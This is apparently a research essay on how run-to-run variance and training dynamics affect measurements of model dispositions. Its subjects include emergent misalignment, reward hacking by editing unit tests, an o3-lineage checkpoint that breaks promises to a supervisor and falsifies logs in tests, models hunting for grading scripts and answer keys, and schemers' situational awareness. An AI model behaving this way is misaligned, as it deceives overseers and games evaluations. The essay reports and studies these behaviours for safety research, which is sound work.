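Let $\sigma$ be the run-to-run spread and $\Delta$ the gap between two groups of $n$ runs each. The difference between the group averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, the gap has to equal $1.96+0.84=2.80$ standard errors, so

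$$n=2\,(2.80)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\approx15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With the illustrative spread of 0.002 nats and gap of 0.0005 nats, each group needs about 251 runs. If every run were the size of the one-billion-parameter run described earlier, training both groups would take about 100 trillion tokens.

Pairing can reduce this number. The researcher uses each seed once in both groups and compares the two runs that share it. If the losses of paired runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of pairs needed is

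$$n_{\text{pairs}}\approx15.7\,(1-\rho)\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

A correlation of 0.9 brings the requirement down to about 25 pairs, or 50 runs instead of 502.

It may be hard to get a correlation that high. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a paper about a training optimiser, reports that losses differed by up to 0.0029 between runs with the same seed, data and settings. That is about three times the standard deviation that the paired differences would have in the example above, which is 0.0009. Parallel hardware can add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and training may amplify the rounding errors.

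*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) provides a real example of pairing runs by seed. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model with three seeds, both with and without a preliminary stage on synthetic data. Without this stage, scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points between seeds. The effect of the stage, measured within each seed, still ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. The experiments at this size used about 1.07 trillion tokens, so the researchers didn't have enough compute to repeat every configuration.

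The formula also requires an estimate of $\sigma$, and a few runs give only a rough one. If losses follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ from three runs extends from about half the measured spread to 6.3 times it. Ten runs narrow this to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. Because the required number of runs is proportional to the square of $\sigma$, a number calculated from three runs could be too low by a factor of about 40.

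### Measurements of the spread in loss

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates two sources of randomness. The researchers trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when they changed only the starting parameters, 0.0072 when they changed only the data order, and 0.0082 when they changed both.

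If the two sources added up, changing both should have given about 0.0105. Five runs per condition are too few to rule out chance, but the paper connects the result to earlier findings that a small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation in final loss. That would make pairing runs by seed less useful, because changing the recipe from A to B is itself a disturbance and might make two runs with the same seed differ almost as much as two runs with different seeds.

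*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a similar figure for a model with 124 million parameters. Going by the ratios in the paper, the losses of two runs that differed in one seed differed by roughly 0.011 to 0.016. This is an average over all of training, so the difference at the end may be smaller.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found less variation in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers repeated each training setup on three separately sampled pools of a billion tokens, going over each pool many times. The standard deviation of the loss ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0032 across setups, even though both the text and the seed changed.

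The table applies the sample-size formula to these figures, for a loss gap of 0.0001 nats and no pairing.

| Model and setup | Spread in final loss | Runs needed per group |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5 billion parameters, batch size 32 | 0.00021 | 69 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, batch size 64, 20 passes over the data | 0.00075 | 880 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, batch size 256 | 0.00318 | 15,900 |
| 300 million parameters, both seeds changed | 0.0082 | 106,000 |

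The figure of 69 is the most encouraging, but it relies on a spread estimated from three runs, so the true requirement could be anything from about 19 to 2,700. Nothing in the table suggests that comparing full runs is a practical way to find a gap of this size at the frontier, where each run costs far more.

A standard deviation alone doesn't show whether a few runs went badly wrong. In *PolyPythias*, two of the ten models with 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in their loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. The researchers found no such outliers at the four smaller sizes. Reports of the spread should therefore include the individual losses.

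Evaluation error can also look like variation between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, an early language model from Google. The standard deviation of the smaller model's error rate across runs was 0.80 percentage points, but the paper estimates that it would have been 0.21 points with unlimited test data. Choosing runs by validation score gained almost nothing, since the top 15% beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set.

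### Different dispositions at the same loss

Much of the early evidence on dispositions also comes from BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pre-trained parameters and training data, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting parameters of a small final layer. On new examples similar to the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

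McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the copies used the shortcut of assuming that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object swap places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such examples ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so the seed alone could determine whether a copy always used the shortcut or usually avoided it.

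The training data presumably contained few examples on which the shortcut gave the wrong answer, so the share $p$ of examples that separate the two dispositions was small, which made the loss gap small. The experiment doesn't show that the gap was zero. If half of the 100 copies had used the shortcut, the sample-size formula implies the comparison could reliably have detected only gaps larger than about 0.56 times the run-to-run spread.

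*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later analysis, which found that the copies with and without the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, meaning regions of low loss surrounded by higher loss. A model would have to pass through higher loss to get from one basin to the other, so further training might leave the shortcut in place even if dropping it would eventually lower the loss.

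D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training recipe is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They pre-trained BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times on the task that McCoy and colleagues had used. Ordinary accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but results on most of the tests for shortcuts varied far more.

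Ordinary accuracy also barely predicted which copies used shortcuts. Its rank correlation with accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' test set was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical. A developer who kept the copy with the best ordinary score would be choosing almost at random whether it used shortcuts. The five pre-trained versions differed by 3.35 points on a benchmark of social stereotypes, more than the top six models on the public leaderboard did, even though those models varied in size, design and training data.

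More recent language models also differ in ways that average scores don't show. In *PolyPythias*, accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but models trained with different seeds often gave different answers to the same questions. Their agreement was about 0.5 for most of training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measured gender bias varied a lot between seeds, though the researchers suspect this reflects unreliable bias tests more than real differences between the models.

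That suspicion applies to any measured spread in dispositions. Suppose each model misbehaves on a share $p$ of $m$ independent test prompts, and $s_D$ is the observed standard deviation of this share between runs. The true spread is then approximately

$$\sigma_D\approx\sqrt{s_D^2-\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

If the models misbehave on 10% of 1,000 prompts and the observed spread is 1.5 percentage points, the true spread is about 1.2 points. With only 100 prompts, sampling alone would produce a spread of 3 points between identical models.

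In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on such advice with many different learning-rate schedules. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower loss was also better aligned, and recorded the largest difference in alignment among those pairs on a 100-point scale.

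With 24 test questions, the largest difference was between 10 and 19 points, depending on the questions and the type of score. With 200 or 320 questions, it fell to between 1.5 and about 4 points, so most of the apparent variation had come from having so few questions. In the largest test, lower loss on the bad advice also correlated with worse alignment, with a coefficient of 0.84.

The training data may explain why this result differs so much from McCoy and colleagues'. McCoy and colleagues' data barely distinguished the shortcut from correct reasoning, whereas every example in the financial data pushed towards harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule instead of the seed, so their experiment doesn't directly measure run-to-run spread.

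### Reinforcement learning and emergent misalignment

In reinforcement learning, each new seed also changes which answers the model samples, and those answers become its training data. *SD-Search* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning generally varies less between seeds. The difference was slight in its own experiments on a three-billion-parameter model, where the standard deviation of average accuracy over five seeds was 0.8 percentage points for two reinforcement learning methods and 0.7 for a supervised one.

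Other recent measurements are similar. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports several coding runs with three seeds each. The standard deviations were about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a seven-billion-parameter model and 0.5 or less for a 32-billion-parameter model. The spread also depends on the starting model. In *PRIOR* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model went through the same reinforcement learning after two kinds of supervised training. Across three seeds, the spread in accuracy was 0.19 points after one kind and 1.08 after the other.

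If the spread is one point, the formula gives about four runs per group to detect a gap of 0.02 in average reward, the figure used in earlier examples. The number rises to about six after allowing for how imprecisely so few runs estimate the spread. However, these measurements are of test accuracy, and the spread in training reward could be different.

Dispositions can vary across seeds much more than accuracy does. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how far a model's actions depend on the reasoning it writes down, which is relevant to whether anyone can infer a motivation from that reasoning. The researchers trained three seeds under each of two reward objectives, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning. Under the accuracy objective, the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign depended on the seed. Under the faithfulness objective, they were +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063.

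The averages differ by 0.056 in favour of the faithfulness objective. With a pooled spread of about 0.067, reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 23 runs per objective, according to the formula. A team that had trained once with each objective could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

Some of this variation may come from timing. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half the rollouts hack, and treats it as a distribution to predict for each recipe. A model that rarely hacks at the start may discover a loophole and exploit it more and more, so its initial behaviour isn't enough to predict the onset. In an invented example, the onset averages step 900 with a standard deviation of 200 steps. If every run stops at step 1,000, about 69% will have reached the onset. The seeds would appear to have produced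 two kinds of model, although nearly all the models would reach the onset with a few hundred more steps.

Experiments on emergent misalignment provide evidence of both kinds of variation. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code with two seeds each and compared them with copies trained on secure code. They scored the models' answers from 0 to 10 for alignment. Training on insecure code made two models significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others with only one. The difference for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 3.06 points with one seed and 4.42 with the other. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was a non-significant 0.99 points with one seed and a significant 2.06 with the other.

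Of the two seeds, the same one gave the larger difference in all five of these models. If both seeds were equally likely to give the larger difference, independently for each model, this would happen only one time in 16. This may be because each seed put the examples in the same order for every model, in which case the results for different models are not fully independent.

The timing also varied. The last checkpoint at which Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models had usually learned most of the insecure coding skill before they became misaligned. If loss follows this skill, then loss would be a poor guide to when the disposition changed.

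Ordinary fine-tuning can also have inconsistent effects on safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained five copies for each combination of model and dataset, differing only in the seed, and measured how often each copy complied with harmful requests. The scores varied even when the models always chose their most probable answer. Sampling answers at random added more variation, in some cases a substantial amount.

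### What a developer can do with one full run

A developer of a frontier model can rarely afford to repeat the whole run. The cheapest substitute is the single-run check from Heineman and colleagues described earlier, which uses the last few checkpoints. Changing the starting parameters moves scores more on some benchmarks than on others, and the check explained 82% of those differences. It explained 86% of the corresponding differences when the data order changed. The check can't show that a disposition differs between runs if the disposition is steady within each one.

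One run may also be unrepresentative. *PolyPythias* shows that its two outlier runs could be recognised from statistics of the models' parameters, even with a method fitted to smaller models. But predicting final performance reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and stopping a run that late saves little compute.

A developer can get more information by branching, which means saving a late checkpoint, continuing training from it several times with different data orders, and comparing the dispositions of the branches. Ten branches that each repeat the last 2% of the run would use 20% as much compute as the run itself. The developer can also branch from the pre-trained model and repeat the whole reinforcement learning stage in each branch.

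What branches miss follows from the standard formula for splitting a variance. If $D$ is the final disposition and $C$ is the checkpoint from which the branches start, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(D\mid C)]+\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[D\mid C]).$$

Branches from one checkpoint estimate only the first term. The second term is the variation that comes from training before the checkpoint, which all the branches share.

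No published study appears to have measured both terms for a motivation, but D'Amour and colleagues' experiment allows an estimate for shortcuts. Each of their pre-trained versions is like a checkpoint with 20 branches. For each test, they report an F statistic, which compares the variation between the five versions with the variation within them. The share of the variance due to pre-training is then approximately

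$$\frac{F-1}{F-1+20}.$$

For McCoy and colleagues' test set, $F$ was 4.95, which gives a share of 16%. For a test with spelling errors, it was 25.11, which gives 55%. Fine-tuning one pre-trained version many times would have missed that share of the variance on each test. These figures are rough because there were only five pre-training runs.

For a late branch of a pre-training run, the missing share could be much larger. The learning rate is usually low by then, so the branches may not have time to move apart. A developer can learn more by branching at several points. If branches from 20% of the way through the run end up with different dispositions and branches from 60% agree, the disposition was probably settled between those points. However, early branches have to run for longer, so they use more compute.

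The other approach is to train small models with many seeds and extrapolate to larger ones. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If both are cut to a tenth, each run takes a hundredth of the compute, so 100 seeds take about as much as one full run. *PolyPythias* gives some support for learning from small models. It measured how much linguistic information the models' internal representations held, and this changed in almost the same way during training at all five sizes.

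The spread between seeds follows no consistent trend with model size. It was smaller in the larger of the two coding models, but in the 1,000-run BERT experiment, the estimated true spread rose from 0.21 points in the smaller model to 2.08 in the larger one. The outliers in *PolyPythias* appeared only at the largest size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models with different seeds gave to each next token. Late in training, the probabilities became more alike in larger models but never did in smaller ones. Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore have overstated how much the larger ones differ.

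Using only one seed at each size would be worse. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when small models learned addition, their performance on longer numbers often fell into a good cluster and a poor one. Depending on the seed, performance could seem to improve steadily with size or to jump suddenly. If a disposition also fell into two clusters, a developer would need enough runs to estimate how the share of models in each cluster changes with size, because the average might not match any actual model.

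A more basic problem is that small models may be incapable of the motivation in question. A reward-seeker needs beliefs about the grader, and a schemer needs situational awareness, including knowledge that it is in training. If small models lack this knowledge, no seed will produce a schemer, and the spread will be zero for a reason that no longer applies at the frontier. Small models could be similarly misleading about emergent misalignment, which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters and hardly at all in the smallest models.

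A developer could give small models some of the missing knowledge, for instance by describing the grader in the prompt. The developer would still need to check that the models can use this information, and the result would apply to models that were told about their situation rather than ones that worked it out.

### Why agreement between seeds is weak evidence of selection

If every run produces the same disposition, it is tempting to conclude that training selected it strongly. With few runs, the agreement may be luck. If $K$ independent runs all agree, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs that would turn out differently is

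$$1-0.05^{1/K}.$$

For two runs, this is 78%, and for ten it is 26%. It takes 59 runs to bring it below 5%.

Even with hundreds of runs, the agreement could come from something they all share. Suppose a pre-trained model already tends to do what users intend, and a developer puts it through reinforcement learning with 100 different seeds. If all 100 models still do what users intend, reinforcement learning may have selected for this tendency or may not have changed it. Zhang and colleagues' runs all started from the same model and used the same financial advice, which may be one reason they ended up so alike.

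Shared data can have the same effect through unnoticed details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. If a quirk of the dataset causes a disposition, every seed will reproduce it, but the agreement will last only until the data changes.

Different seeds can also produce the same goal when there is no loss gap. In Carlsmith's gold-coin example the gap is zero, but every seed might still produce the same one of the two goals because it is easier for the network to learn.

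Models that agree on a test could also be passing it for different reasons, and could behave differently elsewhere. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open-weight models after training on various datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that very small models trained with different seeds got better at understanding ambiguous words in much the same way, but the components most important for doing so were in different layers.

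To find out whether training selects a disposition, a researcher has to vary the starting point as well as the seed, for example by using twin models with opposite dispositions. Suppose one twin seeks reward in 10% of test rollouts and the other in 60%, and the researcher trains both the same way with several seeds. If the averages end up at 12% and 55%, training has done little to select between the dispositions, whereas averages of 12% and 14% would show that it has removed most of the difference. The researcher would still need control runs on neutral data, because an instilled disposition can fade during any further training, even if the disposition doesn't lower the reward.

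## Testing a disposition at successive checkpoints of a real run

A researcher can also test one disposition at several checkpoints of a real run and estimate how strongly training favoured it from how much it changed. Biologists estimate natural selection in the same way, from how common a gene is in successive generations.

In the main example, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research measured reward-seeking at four checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run from the o3 lineage. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

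### Measuring the grader gap

The researchers used the synthetic document fine-tuning described earlier to change what the model believed about its grader, then checked whether its behaviour changed to match. For each belief, they wrote an account of a fictional world in which it was true, and a language model expanded this account into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and academic papers. The documents describe what someone rewards or prefers but never show an AI model acting on that preference, because the model being tested might copy the behaviour.

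Teaching the model a single belief isn't enough to identify its motivation. Suppose the documents say that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and the model starts to write more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. This problem ruined the team's early experiments. After training on documents that describe comprehensions as preferred under EU law, a model that favoured OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and wrote comprehensions for that reason.

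Each set of documents therefore opposes the grader to another authority. One copy of a checkpoint learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer explicit loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same coding tasks. Let $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ be the share of answers with feature $f$ when the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the opposing authority $D$ prefers the alternative. The grader gap is

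$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

If the two copies write comprehensions in 70% and 40% of their answers (invented figures), the gap is 30 percentage points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero, however often it wrote comprehensions.

A rate that is already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further. For this reason, the main results use log-odds. With $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the first and second rates in the formula above, the gap becomes

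$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

In the invented example, this is $0.85-(-0.41)\approx1.25$.

The grader in the documents is an automated OpenAI system that scores code during reinforcement learning. The other three authorities are the worldwide community of developers who use AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, represented by an invented "Digital Code Clarity Act". The team included EU law as a control, expecting it to influence the model least. Besides comprehensions, they tested whether the model used single or double quotation marks, and whether its programs handled errors or stopped when one occurred. None of these choices has a right answer. Testing six pairs of authorities on three features in two directions required 36 fine-tuned copies of every checkpoint.

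### Testing the method on models with known dispositions

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on the three versions of gpt-oss-120b described earlier, which favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every gap correctly indicated the authority that the model favoured. For the grader-favouring model, the gap on comprehensions was 81 points when users were the opposing authority.

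The results on three harder sets of coding tasks were less clear. The method still identified the models that favoured the grader and the leadership, but the user-favouring model slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the user-favouring version had learned its disposition least firmly. Its gaps had still moved towards the user compared with the original's. This suggests that the method is better at detecting a change in one model, which is all a comparison of checkpoints needs, than at showing which authority a model favours overall.

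They also tested two reward hackers from Redwood Research, which had learned through reinforcement learning to pass coding tasks by editing the unit tests. On comprehensions in the short Python tasks, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward hacker. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss-120b model had become more strongly reward-seeking than the Kimi model. The synthetic documents never mentioned the hacks, so the larger gaps probably reflect something broader than the specific hacks the models had learned.

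Each published rate comes from one fine-tuned copy, so chance variation in fine-tuning could also affect the results. In a check on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, five copies trained on different samples of the documents wrote comprehensions in 82% to 86% of their answers. The samples shared more than 80% of their documents and the check used an earlier recipe, so the real variation may be larger. A change in the gap depends on four fine-tuned copies, so their errors combine. If each had an independent error of 2 points, the change would have an error of about 4 points.

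### What changed during the o3 run

Højmark and colleagues compared the checkpoints on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets place the coding inside an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but they scored only the style of the code. The grader gap, averaged over all 14 sets, rose between the early and late checkpoints against every opposing authority.

The table gives the posterior probability of a rise, which is the probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one, given the answers the team collected.

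| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Broken promises | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The gap between the grader and users probably fell on the ethical dilemmas instead of rising. In the ten sets built around ethical conflicts, 20 of the 30 probabilities were above 0.95.

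The pairs without the grader changed much less on average. The probability of a rise was 0.623 for users against leadership, 0.980 for users against EU law, and 0.835 for leadership against EU law. The researchers conclude that the change was specific to the grader and not a general shift in how the model responds to authorities.

A simple model, which they don't use themselves, helps to check that conclusion. Suppose a share $w_G$ of answers follow the grader and a share $w_D$ follow the opposing authority, while the remaining answers have feature $f$ at the same rate $b$ in both copies. Then

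$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})=w_G+(1-w_G-w_D)\,b,$$
$$R(G_{\neg f},D_f)=w_D+(1-w_G-w_D)\,b,$$

and the grader gap is $w_G-w_D$. It could therefore rise because the model follows the grader more often or because it follows the other authority less often. The flat gap between users and leadership doesn't rule out the latter, since the model could have lost interest in both equally. But in that case their gaps against EU law should have fallen, unless the model had also stopped following EU law. Both probably rose slightly. The model's written reasoning also hardly ever mentioned any authority except the grader, which suggests that $w_D$ was small throughout.

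The team then replaced coding style with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, the model gets the access it needs only if it promises a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it, with approximate 95% intervals based on about 300 attempts per rate.

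| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% (35–46%) | 24% (20–29%) | 16 points |
| Late | 87% (83–90%) | 9% (6–13%) | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before fine-tuning, so the documents did not make it more willing to break them. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they all brought honesty to mind.

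The same fine-tuned copies took a second test, Log Falsification, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The model's beliefs about the grader again had a small effect at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

### Inferring selection from a change over time

Biologists have a standard way to turn a change like this into an estimate of selection. Take an organism with one copy of each gene, and suppose that a gene variant multiplies its carriers' average number of offspring by $e^s$ relative to everyone else's. If $p_t$ is the share of the population with the variant in generation $t$, the odds $p_t/(1-p_t)$ grow by a factor of $e^s$ per generation. So

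$$\operatorname{logit}p_t=\operatorname{logit}p_0+st,\qquad \hat s=\frac{\operatorname{logit}p_T-\operatorname{logit}p_0}{T}.$$

The slope of the log-odds over time is the strength of selection. If the variant goes from 10% to 30% of the population in 50 generations, the log-odds rise by 1.35 and $\hat s$ is 1.35/50 = 0.027, so carriers have about 2.7% more offspring than non-carriers.

This is the replicator equation used earlier for rollouts, with reproductive advantage in place of the reward gap. *Physics of RL* also compares its equations to replicator dynamics, "with a few additional moving pieces".

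The honesty results give a rough example. If almost no answers followed the leadership, the gaps of 16 and 78 points are also the shares of answers that followed the grader. On that assumption, the log-odds of following the grader rose from −1.66 to 1.27, a change of 2.9 with a sampling error of about ±0.6. If the two checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart (an invented number), the slope would be 0.0029 per step.

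Converting that slope into a reward gap requires knowing how far a given difference in reward moves the log-odds in one step. This depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and, as explained earlier, how common the behaviour is. Under a plain policy gradient on one parameter, the same slope corresponds to a reward gap 2.8 times as large when 10% of rollouts show the behaviour as when half do.

A researcher might get around this by tracking another behaviour in the same run whose reward gap is easy to measure. If that behaviour had a reward gap of 0.02 and its log-odds rose twice as fast as those of grader-following, from a similar starting share, the gap for grader-following would be about 0.01. But the shares would have to be measured in the training rollouts. A model that follows the grader in 78% of answers to an honesty test, after training on documents about that same conflict, may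 do so far less often in ordinary training.

Gene frequencies also change by luck, which biologists call genetic drift. In a population of $N$ individuals, drift over $T$ generations gives the log-odds a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{N\,p(1-p)}},$$

provided $p$ doesn't change too much. The table applies this to the variant that rose from 10% to 30%, using a typical share of 20%.

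| Population size | Standard deviation from drift | Observed change of 1.35, in standard deviations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 7.6 |

The same rise is strong evidence of selection in the largest population but no evidence in the smallest. When biologists don't know the effective population size, they can start several populations from the same stock and keep them in the same conditions. Selection tends to push the variant in the same direction in all of them. If the variant had no effect and was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in five out of five populations only one time in 32. Sampling more individuals from a single population doesn't help, because it only measures more precisely how much the variant's frequency changed in that population.

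The o3 run is a single population, and no one knows what corresponds to its $N$. All 36 copies and 14 sets of tasks were used to test the same few checkpoints. A probability of 1.000 therefore means the late checkpoint almost certainly had a larger gap than the early one, but it doesn't give the chance that a second run would change the same way. Even a steady rise over four checkpoints could happen by chance. If each of the three steps were equally likely to go up or down, all three would go up one time in eight. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from one run. Repeating the run from the early checkpoint with new seeds would be the most direct way to rule out drift.

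Luck still seems unlikely to explain the whole change. The honesty gap grew nearly fivefold, and Redwood's reward hackers, which came from two other models, moved in the same direction. But their training deliberately rewarded hacking, so they show that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, not that it tends to in an ordinary run.

Replicates would also not rule out what biologists call hitchhiking, in which a gene variant with no effect of its own spreads because it sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome. This can happen in every population started from the same stock. Similarly, reward-seeking could rise in every run as a side effect of something else that training rewards, such as paying closer attention to what a task requires. *Physics of RL* mentions that subtler mechanisms than direct selection can make a pattern of reasoning more common, but leaves them out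 of its model.

A rise in the grader gap doesn't show that grader-following rollouts earned more reward than others, and the o3 study doesn't report the difference in reward. A developer with access to the run could measure it at the same checkpoints, by sorting rollouts or by instructing the model to seek reward. If the disposition rose fastest when the reward gap was largest, selection would be a much more convincing explanation.

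### Motivation or ability

The grader gap could also grow without any change in motivation, because it depends on whether the model recalls what the documents said while working on a task, as well as whether it then acts on it. Suppose the model recalls the documents with probability $r$ and, when it does, follows the grader with probability $g$. The gap is then about $rg$. If $r$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while $g$ stays at 0.5 because the motivation hasn't changed, the gap grows from 10 to 40 percentage points.

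Something similar happened during the o3 run. On the ten sets of tasks with ethical conflicts, Højmark and colleagues looked at the 20% of answers with the longest reasoning. The early checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims in about 1% of them and the late one in about 11%. When asked directly, all four checkpoints could state what the grader preferred almost perfectly, so the increase didn't come from learning the documents better. The late checkpoint's mentions were also usually more accurate. In one set of tasks, the share that matched the documents rose from 63% to 94%.

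To allow for this, the team repeated the comparison using only answers in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference and made no mistakes about the others. The average grader gap still rose, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opponent, compared with 0.598 to 0.889 for the pairs without the grader. They conclude that better recall explains only part of the rise.

This is reasonable, though the filter left very little data from the early checkpoint. At most 1.1% of that checkpoint's answers qualified in each set of tasks with an ethical conflict, and the averages for the grader pairs use only seven or eight of the 14 sets. The filter may also make the comparison uneven, because early answers that mention the grader unprompted are rare and may be unusual in other ways, while the late ones are more typical of their checkpoint.

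Recall may not be purely a matter of ability, either. A model may think of the grader more often because it is more motivated to satisfy the grader. To separate ability from motivation, researchers could teach both checkpoints a useful fact unrelated to grading, such as a faster way to sort a list, and measure how often each uses it in its code. If the late checkpoint used such facts more often by a similar factor, better recall would be enough to explain much of the rise.

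The researchers checked several other explanations. The rise still appeared when they compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning, and when they measured it in percentage points instead of log-odds. The late checkpoint found the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, by 0.2 to 0.9 points on a 20-point scale, but this was true for every authority. The researchers couldn't rule out that a model that is better at programming simply associates code more with graders than with users or company leaders. They suggest a test that opposes the grader to Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code, but they haven't run it.

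The team got a different result from a version of the experiment that took less compute, in which they stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt instead of training on documents. When the preferences were in the user's message, the grader gap against users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, but the gap against leadership went from 50 to 48. When the preferences were in the system or developer message, which models treat as more authoritative, both gaps were larger at the early checkpoint.

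Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint more often suspected a test, which made its choices harder to interpret. It also followed ordinary instructions less reliably, which would shrink the gap too. Both explanations are plausible, but the team acknowledges that the results from prompts would look much the same if reward-seeking had not increased. They also favour the document method partly because it found the rise they had expected. The same finding can't then be independent evidence that the rise is real, so the case for the document method depends mainly on the tests with known dispositions.

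### Other reports of grader awareness during training

Even within the o3 run, the evidence from written reasoning is mixed. Højmark and colleagues cite an analysis by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), which found that the model reasoned more about tests and oversight as training went on. But when they looked for transcripts in which the model said it was trying to satisfy a grader, the rate was about the same at the early and late checkpoints on most tests. The rate was higher at the early checkpoint when the prompt stated conflicting preferences.

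Actions aimed at the grader followed the same pattern, except in tests that were designed to bring out reward-seeking and let the model run commands on a computer. In those tests, the model searched for grading scripts or answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts, and more often at the late checkpoint. A developer who tracked only one of these measures could conclude that reward-seeking was rising, steady or falling, depending on the measure.

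Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, provide evidence from another developer. The figure of about 5% for Claude Opus 4.8, mentioned earlier, is a rate of grader awareness and doesn't show how that awareness changed during training. Early snapshots of the model already speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to match, so this behaviour can appear before the end of a run.

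The card for Claude Fable 5 does describe a trend. Simple classifiers reading the model's internal activations could detect whether it was in an environment that was easy to exploit for reward. This distinction became stronger over training, as did the unwritten reasoning about graders mentioned earlier. Højmark and colleagues point out that these results measure grader awareness, not reward-seeking, because a model can notice its grader without trying to please it. The results do come from a separate training run, which further tests on o3 could not provide. But they would count as a replicate only if someone measured the same disposition in both runs.

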